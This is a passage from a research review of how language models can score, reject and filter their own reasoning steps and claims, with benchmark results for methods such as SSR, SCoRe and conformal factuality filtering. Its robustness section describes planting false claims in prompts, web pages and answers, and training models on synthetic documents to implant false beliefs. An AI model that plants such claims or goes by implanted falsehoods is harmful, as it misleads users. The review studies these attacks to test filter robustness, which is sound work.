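The barrier is relative because a fixed drop of 0.3 would be impossible on a problem the model solves only 20% of the time.

Labelling stops at the first rejection because even a sound step has low recoverability if it follows a serious mistake. Labelling every step below the barrier "reject" lowered Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 64.6% to 57.1% and made the system use more tokens.

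*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) handles inherited errors by giving each step one probability of breaking valid reasoning and another of repairing an earlier error. The chance that the reasoning is valid after a step is then

valid after = (1 − break) × valid before + repair × (1 − valid before)

Suppose the chance is 0.90 before a step with a break probability of 0.30 and a repair probability of 0.10. That step lowers the chance to 0.64. If the next step has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.05, the chance is still only about 0.65, but the low break probability shows that this step didn't cause the drop.

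SSR's labels are still noisy. "Clearly" means by more than one standard error, so a prefix exactly on the barrier would appear clearly below it about one time in six at each check. If recoverability declines gradually, the step that crosses the barrier may also be only the last of several harmful ones. The labels should work better when the decline is sudden. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows sudden declines in some of Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to mathematics competition problems. The model often succeeded when it continued from early prefixes of these solutions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later prefix and stayed low.

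### Learning to compare steps

Retrying after a correctly rejected step helps only if the model can produce a better one. To test this, the researchers sampled alternative steps from the same prefix. In one case, 27 candidates had a median recoverability of 0.938, and only two were at or below 0.5. Across the three models, 6.0% to 11.5% of candidates were significantly worse than the best one. A filter could therefore help by replacing only a few steps.

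To teach the adapter this comparison, the researchers paired good and bad candidates from the same prefix. For each pair, they added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

penalty = log(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the scores of the good and bad candidates before conversion to probabilities. The penalty is 0.20 if the good candidate scores 1.5 higher, 0.69 if they tie and 1.70 if it scores 1.5 lower. Raising or lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the penalty, so the adapter can't reduce it just by detecting that a problem is hard.

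In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the adapter learns from whether its decisions lead to correct answers. The system produces eight solutions to each problem, with some randomness in what it accepts. Each solution's score is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, minus the group's average. If six of the eight are right, each right one gets 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. Training then makes the accept and reject decisions from right solutions more likely and those from wrong solutions less likely.

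This is a crude way to assign credit, because a sensible rejection in a failed solution counts as a mistake. Even so, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 4.6 points lower without this stage.

### Results on competition mathematics

The researchers tested SSR on 293 problems from five sets: AIME 2025, two years of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and the easy and hard halves of OlymMATH. They compared it with random rejection, with resampling where the model's token probabilities were low, and with a vote among eight complete solutions. They also ran LATTS, an earlier method that rejects and resamples steps using an external verifier. Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025) had tested that method on smaller models in *LATTS*.

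The table gives the average accuracy over the five sets, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% |
| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14×) | 20.9% (1.26×) | 60.3% (1.14×) |
| Low-confidence resampling | 58.2% (0.98×) | 22.9% (1.04×) | 59.3% (1.00×) |
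| LATTS | 56.2% (1.14×) | 24.8% (1.12×) | 56.3% (1.11×) |
| SSR | 64.6% (1.21×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 66.8% (1.28×) |
| Majority vote of eight | 62.4% (8.11×) | 30.2% (8.06×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

SSR gained 5.4 to 10.1 points over a single attempt and used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. Random rejection made no difference on average, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. The model that writes the steps never changes, so better writing can't explain it either. SSR is therefore unusually good evidence that a model's own network, with some training, can identify steps worth replacing.

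The comparisons with random rejection and LATTS are less precise than they look in the table. On the two OlymMATH sets, which have 100 problems each, every score for these two methods is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the researchers may have run them on only 30 problems from each set. All fifteen single-attempt scores also correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is very unlikely for averages of three separate runs, as the paper describes them. SSR still beat the single attempt on every set with every model, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

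Voting beat SSR by 3.8 points with gpt-oss-20b. It won on four of the five sets, including the easy half of OlymMATH (93.0% to 81.7%). But on the hard half, SSR beat voting with all three models, by 2.0 to 8.7 points. A vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, which is less likely on hard problems. Step rejection can make right answers more common. With eight solutions per problem, at least one method of combining them was more accurate than SSR for each model, by 0.5 to 3.8 points.

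The researchers didn't combine SSR with voting, and using both might not give the sum of their separate gains. Uscidda and colleagues found that a strict threshold was best for a single solution, but looser ones were better for voting across many solutions. They attribute this to strict selection making the solutions more alike.

LATTS also did much better in its original tests. With 32 solutions per problem, it helped a Llama model with 1 billion parameters match one with 405 billion on 500 competition problems. The verifier had 7 billion parameters and special training in mathematics, so it could probably catch many mistakes that the small model couldn't. A verifier helps less when the model it checks is already a strong reasoner.

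### Hard problems and bad steps

A scorer can look accurate without being able to choose between candidate steps for the same problem. Suppose nine of ten candidate steps on an easy problem are good, but only one of ten on a hard problem. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every step of the easy problem and 0.3 to every step of the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 when the steps are pooled. Within each problem, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't be used to decide which step to keep.

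Xiong and colleagues therefore measured AUROC both for pooled candidates and for candidates from the same prefix. They compared SSR with several other scorers, including an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a predictor that used only a step's length and position. Scorers with a high pooled AUROC did not reliably choose well among candidates from the same prefix, where SSR was stronger. When they trained SSR without the same-prefix pairs, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%. This supports their view that recognising bad steps is a separate skill from recognising hard problems and needs its own training.

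### How much to reject

Rejecting more steps helped Qwen3-14B only up to a point.

| Target rejection rate | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60.3% | 1.07× |
| 12.5% | 62.1% | 1.14× |
| 17.8% | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| 22.0% | 64.6% | 1.27× |
| 30.0% | 64.7% | 1.37× |

The lowest rate produced more than half of the gain. Accuracy levelled off between rates of 17.8% and 30% but didn't fall, even though the stricter settings must have rejected many good steps. This is probably because the replacements were usually good too.

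Step length mattered more. Accuracy was about 64% to 65% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but only 54.7% with 256-token steps and 54.4% with 512-token steps, no better than a single attempt. The limit of 12 rejections may have lowered accuracy with 256-token steps, since a typical solution had 63 steps and would have needed about 14 rejections to meet the target rate. With 512-token steps, it would have needed only about seven, so the limit doesn't explain that result. Short steps may change the chance of success too little for the adapter to judge them. This suggests that SSR may work poorly on single claims, which are even shorter.

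### Training models to check and revise

Other researchers have trained the model that writes the answers to check its own work. This can produce larger gains, but makes it harder to tell whether the checking caused them.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to revise complete answers. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections barely worked. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model made different ones and tended to leave its first answer unchanged. Their method, SCoRe, trains the model on the mistakes it currently makes. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then trains both, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for making a correct one wrong.

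| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only slightly more wrong answers. In filter terms, SCoRe mainly reduced false rejections. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was trained on programming problems, corrections rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

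In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the answer, and to try again whenever the check failed. Fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4%. But fine-tuning the original model on the same number of ordinary long solutions from a stronger model raised it to 80.2%, so much of the gain to 81.6% probably came from learning to write longer solutions, not from checking.

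They also compared two ways of checking an answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it accepted 91% of right answers and rejected 57% of wrong ones. When it only examined the answer, it accepted 83% of right answers and rejected 68% of wrong ones. Solving again was more accurate overall because it accepted more right answers. Examining the answer looks slightly better as a filter, because passing that check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 2.6, compared with 2.1 for solving again.

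*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these methods to scoring individual claims. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model writes a short critique and a verdict after every step. Training raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.2% to 48.4%. The trained model scored 48.5% with the critiques switched off, so writing them did not make its answers more accurate. In its final verdicts, the model accepted 89.8% of right answers but rejected only 42.6% of wrong ones. Rejected steps also stayed in the text with their critiques, whereas SSR removes a rejected step and has the model write another.

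Training a model to check its own solutions can make it better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, small models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at mathematics as models trained to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% accuracy after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving, and the version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Training on solving did little to improve judgement.

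Training on judging also made the model's checks more useful in a majority vote. Before this training, or after training on solving instead, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own verdicts to the vote changed accuracy by −3.6 to +0.2 points. After training on judging, adding them changed accuracy by 0 to +3.4 points. The largest gain amounts to one extra problem on a 30-question competition.

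### Beyond mathematics

SSR's training requires problems whose answers a program can check, because the researchers use that check to estimate recoverability and reward correct solutions. Training used about 1,000 competition problems and took around 200 hours on one server for each model. Every test was in mathematics, so there is no direct evidence that an adapter trained this way would detect a bad step in a medical or legal argument.

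Fadeeva and colleagues trained their scorers on mathematics, but using them to accept or resample steps also improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers in other subjects. Compared with a plain vote among 25 solutions, which used about as many generated tokens, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 70.3% on science questions and from 46.6% to 54.5% on commonsense questions. These scorers were much larger than the model they checked, so a self-trained adapter might not transfer as well.

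The evidence from Ma and colleagues is closer to self-checking. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step everyday reasoning, and from 37.9% to 61.6% on FOLIO, a test of logic. But the original model had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably exaggerates the gains. The standard instruction-trained version scored 81.2% on StrategyQA and the same 61.6% on FOLIO.

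## Does filtering hold up under misleading claims and changed data?

SSR's adapter was trained and tested on competition mathematics. In ordinary use, a filter will also have to handle misleading text, unfamiliar questions and mistakes that the model fails to detect. Each needs its own test, because a filter can pass one and fail another.

A filter may have to judge the false claim that a rabbit has six legs. The model may have written it through an ordinary sampling error, if it usually answers four but answers six in one attempt. Someone else may have planted the claim among the model's true ones, for instance on a web page that the model reads. The source of the questions or claims may also change, so that a threshold chosen on questions about mammals has to work on questions about insects. Or the model may have learned in training that rabbits have six legs and believe it, in the sense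 that it gives and defends that answer whenever anyone asks.

Self-scoring is weakest against falsehoods the model has learned as true. A slip or a planted claim conflicts with what the model has learned, so the discrimination step can detect it. When the data comes from a new source, often only the threshold needs adjusting, which can be done with new labelled examples. But the model scores falsehoods it has learned as true as highly as its true claims, so no threshold can remove them without removing true claims as well.

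### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* compares errors a model repeats consistently with errors it makes only some of the time. Whenever a model answered a trivia or science question incorrectly, the researchers drew 15 more answers from it and counted the error as repeated if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table averages the results over four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and both sets of questions.

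| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Agreement between samples was the best score for detecting slips but was worse than chance for repeated errors, which are by definition errors on which the samples agree. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true, also did worse on repeated errors, and this drop is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. P(True) still helped a little on average, but its AUROC was only 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions. All of these scores rated short, complete answers, not steps in a chain of reasoning.

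The researchers trained a small classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal states to detect its repeated errors on science questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a classifier that used Llama 3.1 70B's internal states raised this to 0.879. The second model probably helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

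### Falsehoods learned in training

A model can repeat an error without believing it, so a cleaner test is to deliberately give it a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with ordinary web text. One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They did this for 24 falsehoods, mostly one at a time, and then asked the model to find what was false in a passage containing the falsehood.

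The trained models usually failed, except on the least plausible falsehoods. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model given the same kind of training, held on to its false beliefs about equally well however long it reasoned, up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

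One of the exceptions shows how a filter could work. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A discrimination step can only help if a model can reject claims that it would use in its own writing. The model could probably do so here because much of what it had learned contradicts the inverse cube law. Little of what a model learns contradicts a wrong baking temperature, so it may miss plausible errors of that kind, which are the ones a filter most needs to catch. Slocum and colleagues didn't use scores or a threshold, so this is indirect evidence about filtering.

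Models are more likely to drop a falsehood that appears only in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues also tried persuasive prompts, choosing the best of 20 for each falsehood. The model used the false claims in its work but often abandoned them when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for the same difference inside Qwen3-8B, using a technique that translates activity in the middle of the network into words. When a model that had not been trained on a false fact processed text asserting it, words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced much more often if the fact was in the prompt than if the prompt contained no such fact. Training the model on the fact removed this increase. The information a filter needs therefore seems to be present when a false claim comes from the prompt, but not when the model learned it in training.

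The internal evidence is mixed, though. Slocum and colleagues applied classifiers to a model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers mostly labelled prompted falsehoods as true. The prompts were designed to be as convincing as possible, which may explain the mixed results.

If a prompt is misleading, a system can score each claim in a fresh session without the prompt. This works best for claims that make sense on their own. A step such as "so she has 12 left" can't be understood without the question, and if the question contains the false premise, including it gives the scorer that premise too.

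Training can also weaken a model's resistance to false prompts. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it covered. After training, the model answered simple questions about new false facts in its prompt as if those facts were its own knowledge 86% of the time, up from 9%. Words for falsehood also no longer appeared.

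### Errors shared by the writer and the scorer

SelfCheck has the model redo a step without seeing the original, to avoid a biased judgement. *Verification Mirage* suggests that this often fails. When six models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. When they retried the questions they had got wrong, with the first answer hidden, they made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

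A narrower question worked somewhat better. The model compared its answer with a rival answer and wrote a question about the smallest visible difference between them. It then answered that question in a fresh session without seeing either answer. This check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. Based on the published counts, that would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 43% to 46%, a small gain for so much extra work. With a refined version, the share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer.

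Letting the model revise its answers didn't solve the problem. After five rounds of answering and checking, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were right.

These tests covered whole answers, but Pandit and colleagues provide some evidence on individual steps from their olympiad solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions, and both it and GPT-5 were more likely to accept correct steps in their own solutions than in others'. For Gemini at least, a greater tendency to accept its own steps, whether correct or not, would explain both results. It would reject fewer correct steps but keep more errors. Part of the difference comes from how hard the errors are to find, because GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 all found mistakes more easily in the solutions by Claude,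 the weakest of the three.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that models whose judgements agreed more with their own work repeated more medical mistakes, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. They had ten models produce something on request, such as a valid example of a concept, and later judge whether it met the request. They then compared each model's agreement with itself to how often it repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed. An increase of 0.1 on the agreement scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

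With only ten models, this is a loose association, and a model that tends to approve everything would look consistent even if it wasn't. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Someone choosing between models might treat high self-agreement as a mild warning, but a filter can't use it to decide which claims to drop.

### How Chen and colleagues tested conformal filtering

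The most thorough test with changed data and planted claims concerns conformal filtering, which sets its threshold from labelled examples. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give the model a reference text along with the question, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents for the model to use. They assumed the right text was always available.

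| Questions | Number used | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, short biographies | 601 | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH, competition problems | 1,050 | Background knowledge written by gpt-5-nano |
| Natural Questions, real search queries | 1,000 | A passage containing the answer |

They compared two kinds of scorer. Prompted scorers are language models prompted to rate each claim, and those tested ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Entailment scorers are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another, in this case whether the reference supports the claim.

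Only some of the results concern self-scoring. In most experiments, gpt-5-nano wrote the answers and a different model scored them. The same model did both in the tests of changed calibration data (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M) and in one comparison of compute use (gpt-oss-20b).

The scorers also usually saw the reference text, which a model checking its own reasoning doesn't have. Without a Wikipedia page to compare it with, a model checking a biography has to know the facts already. When Qwen3-4B scored claims without the reference, the filter kept fewer true claims on all three sets of questions. Self-scoring without a reference would therefore probably do worse than most of these results suggest.

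gpt-5-nano assigned the labels. On 200 claims from biographies, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. So it was about as good as a single human labeller, but the task was ambiguous enough that any of the three could often be wrong. Chen and colleagues published most of their results as graphs without exact values.

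### A threshold from another model's claims

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of setting the filtering threshold with claims from a different source. They had a model write answers and score its own claims, then set the threshold once with 50 questions answered by the same model and once with 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, in which GPT-4 wrote the claims.

When the threshold was set using GPT-4's claims, factuality (the share of filtered answers with no false claims) fell below the target. The shortfall was larger at strict targets, and for Qwen3-4B it was largest on MATH. This is probably because different models' errors get different scores. Suppose GPT-4's false claims rarely score above 0.7, while Qwen3-4B's often reach 0.9 (the numbers are invented). A threshold that removes nearly all of GPT-4's errors would keep many of Qwen3-4B's.

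Differences in labelling might also explain some of the shortfall. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the test claims, so the two sets may differ in what counts as false as well as in who wrote them.

Some entailment scorers still met the target for Qwen3-4B's answers, but the filter kept far fewer true claims. These scorers did worse on Llama-3.2-3B's answers, so their apparent robustness depended on the model that wrote the claims. Anyone who replaces the model in a filtered system, even with a better one, should label new examples and set the threshold again.

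### Planted false claims

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in each answer with false ones. They had gpt-5-nano rewrite a claim as a mistake a model might plausibly make. They then used a second prompt to check whether the model could have produced the false claim itself, and generated another if not. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims and left the threshold unchanged.

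Factuality fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose, for all three scoring models and on all three sets of questions. On MATH, it dropped quickly even when 10% of the claims were planted, perhaps because changing one number can make a mathematical claim false without making it look different.

The drop is this large partly because a single retained error makes the whole answer count as a failure. Suppose filtering normally leaves 90% of answers free of false claims. If someone plants one false claim in each answer before filtering, and the filter misses 30% of them independently of its other mistakes, the share of clean answers falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. That is far below a 90% guarantee, even though catching 70% of planted errors may be respectable for a scorer.

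Raising the target helped in some cases, but the filter then deleted most of the true claims as well. Chen and colleagues also planted false claims in the calibration examples. When the test answers contained 25% planted claims, calibrating on examples with only 10% left factuality well below target. Calibrating on examples with 25% restored it, as the theory predicts, because the calibration examples and test answers again came from the same source. But many more answers came out empty, especially on MATH, because the scorers did not separate planted claims from true ones and the only safe threshold removed both.

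This remedy also requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect. Someone planting false claims can add more, or write more convincing ones, after the threshold is fixed.

### Why an empty answer counts as factual

An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. Conformal filtering needs this rule to guarantee a success rate, since when every claim in an answer is false, the filter can succeed only by deleting them all. But the rule also lets a filter meet its target by deleting nearly everything.

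This happened in Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop tests. At the 95% target on Natural Questions, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers counted as fully supported, but more than nine in ten of those were empty. Only 9.7% of all filtered answers still contained any claims, and just 71.7% of these were fully supported. The result was better on TriviaQA, where 48.4% of answers kept at least one claim and 95.1% of those were fully supported.

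Chen and colleagues proposed four measures that expose the problem. Say a system answers 100 questions, and 70 of its answers contain enough correct information to work out the right answer. After filtering, 20 answers are empty, 72 contain only true claims, and 8 still contain a false one. Only 42 still have enough correct information. (These numbers are invented.)

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
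|---|---|---|
| Usual factuality | (72 + 20) / 100 | 92% |
| Non-empty rate | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Factuality of non-empty answers | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Sufficient correctness | 42 / 100 | 42% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | 42 / 70 | 60% |

The last measure separates the filter's failures from the generator's. The filter can only remove claims, so it could not have fixed the 30 answers that lacked the necessary information from the start, but it caused 28 failures among the other 70. In the real tests, the gap between the last two measures was widest on MATH and Natural Questions, where more of the original answers lacked necessary information.

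At strict targets, every kind of scorer kept only a small share of the true claims. Losing true claims matters more than the factuality rate when a filter is meant to improve reasoning, because the model has to answer from the claims that remain.

### Which scorers worked best

Prompted scorers did better when they gave a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict, especially on MATH. Averaging five ratings also helped. Asking the scorer to reason first or to point out supporting evidence in the reference did not reliably help.

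Larger scorers weren't reliably better. Llama models improved with size, but SmolLM2 models didn't, and Qwen3-0.6B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss wasn't consistently better than the 20-billion-parameter one. Small models may understand text well enough for this task when they are given the reference. Without it, a larger model's greater knowledge should help more, so these null results may not apply to plain self-scoring.

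On biographies, the entailment scorer that read the whole reference at once matched or beat the prompted scorers. Chen and colleagues say it uses more than 100 times less computation, but their estimates for a single call imply about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. They may have been counting five ratings per claim, which would raise the first figure to about 147.

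On MATH, the prompted scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, with similar factuality. This makes sense because a background text can support a general rule but not every calculation that uses it. Entailment scorers also need a text to compare claims with, so they can't replace self-scoring where none exists.

In the direct comparison of self-scoring with another scorer, which used biographies written by gpt-oss-20b, filtering with the model's own scores kept more true claims than filtering with Qwen3-8B's scores, and more of the filtered answers contained enough correct information. This doesn't rule out a bias towards its own errors, because gpt-oss-20b may simply be better than Qwen3-8B at judging claims.

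### Corrupted reasoning and irrelevant facts

Chen and colleagues planted claims in finished answers. Other researchers have interfered with reasoning in progress, but they measured whether the model recovered, not whether a filter would have removed the bad claims. No one seems to have directly tested a filter that relies on the model's own claim scores on corrupted reasoning chains, questions with false premises or reworded versions of the same question.

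Recovery can depend on style as well as content. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing the model's reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to below 8%, and most of the models wrote much shorter reasoning chains. Scores based on a model's wording might be just as sensitive to style, in which case rephrasing a claim could move it across the threshold.

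Prompting the model to doubt itself seems to help it recover from off-topic steps much more than from plausible errors. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a corrupted step early in the chain raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points when the step came from an unrelated topic, but by only about one point when it contained a false fact or a wrong inference.

Von Recum and colleagues also tested newer models on Tyen and colleagues' error-finding tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the error in an average of 84% of cases across the five tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4. PaLM 2 had written the faulty steps, so this shows progress in checking another model's work.

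Training may also help models recover from damaged reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models trained to judge their own solutions recovered from planted mistakes more often than the original models or models trained only to solve problems. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes training this skill directly by giving the model reasoning chains with a corrupted section and rewarding only correct final answers, so nobody has to label the steps.

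A missing claim is harder to detect than a false one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that process images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on reasoning chains with planted flaws. All six had the most trouble with chains that left out a premise. A filter that scores claims one at a time won't detect such a gap.

Irrelevant facts can also cause errors, even when they are true. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added up to 15 irrelevant facts to mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of supermarkets on a campus. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. On five-step problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 26% with one irrelevant fact to 2% with 15 for GPT-4.1, and from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta.

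A filter that checks only whether each claim is true would keep all of these facts. It would need to check whether a claim helps answer the question, which is closer to what SSR's adapter learned to score. Yang and colleagues tried something similar with a separately trained scorer that rated partial solutions during a search. The scorer improved results by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those it was trained on.
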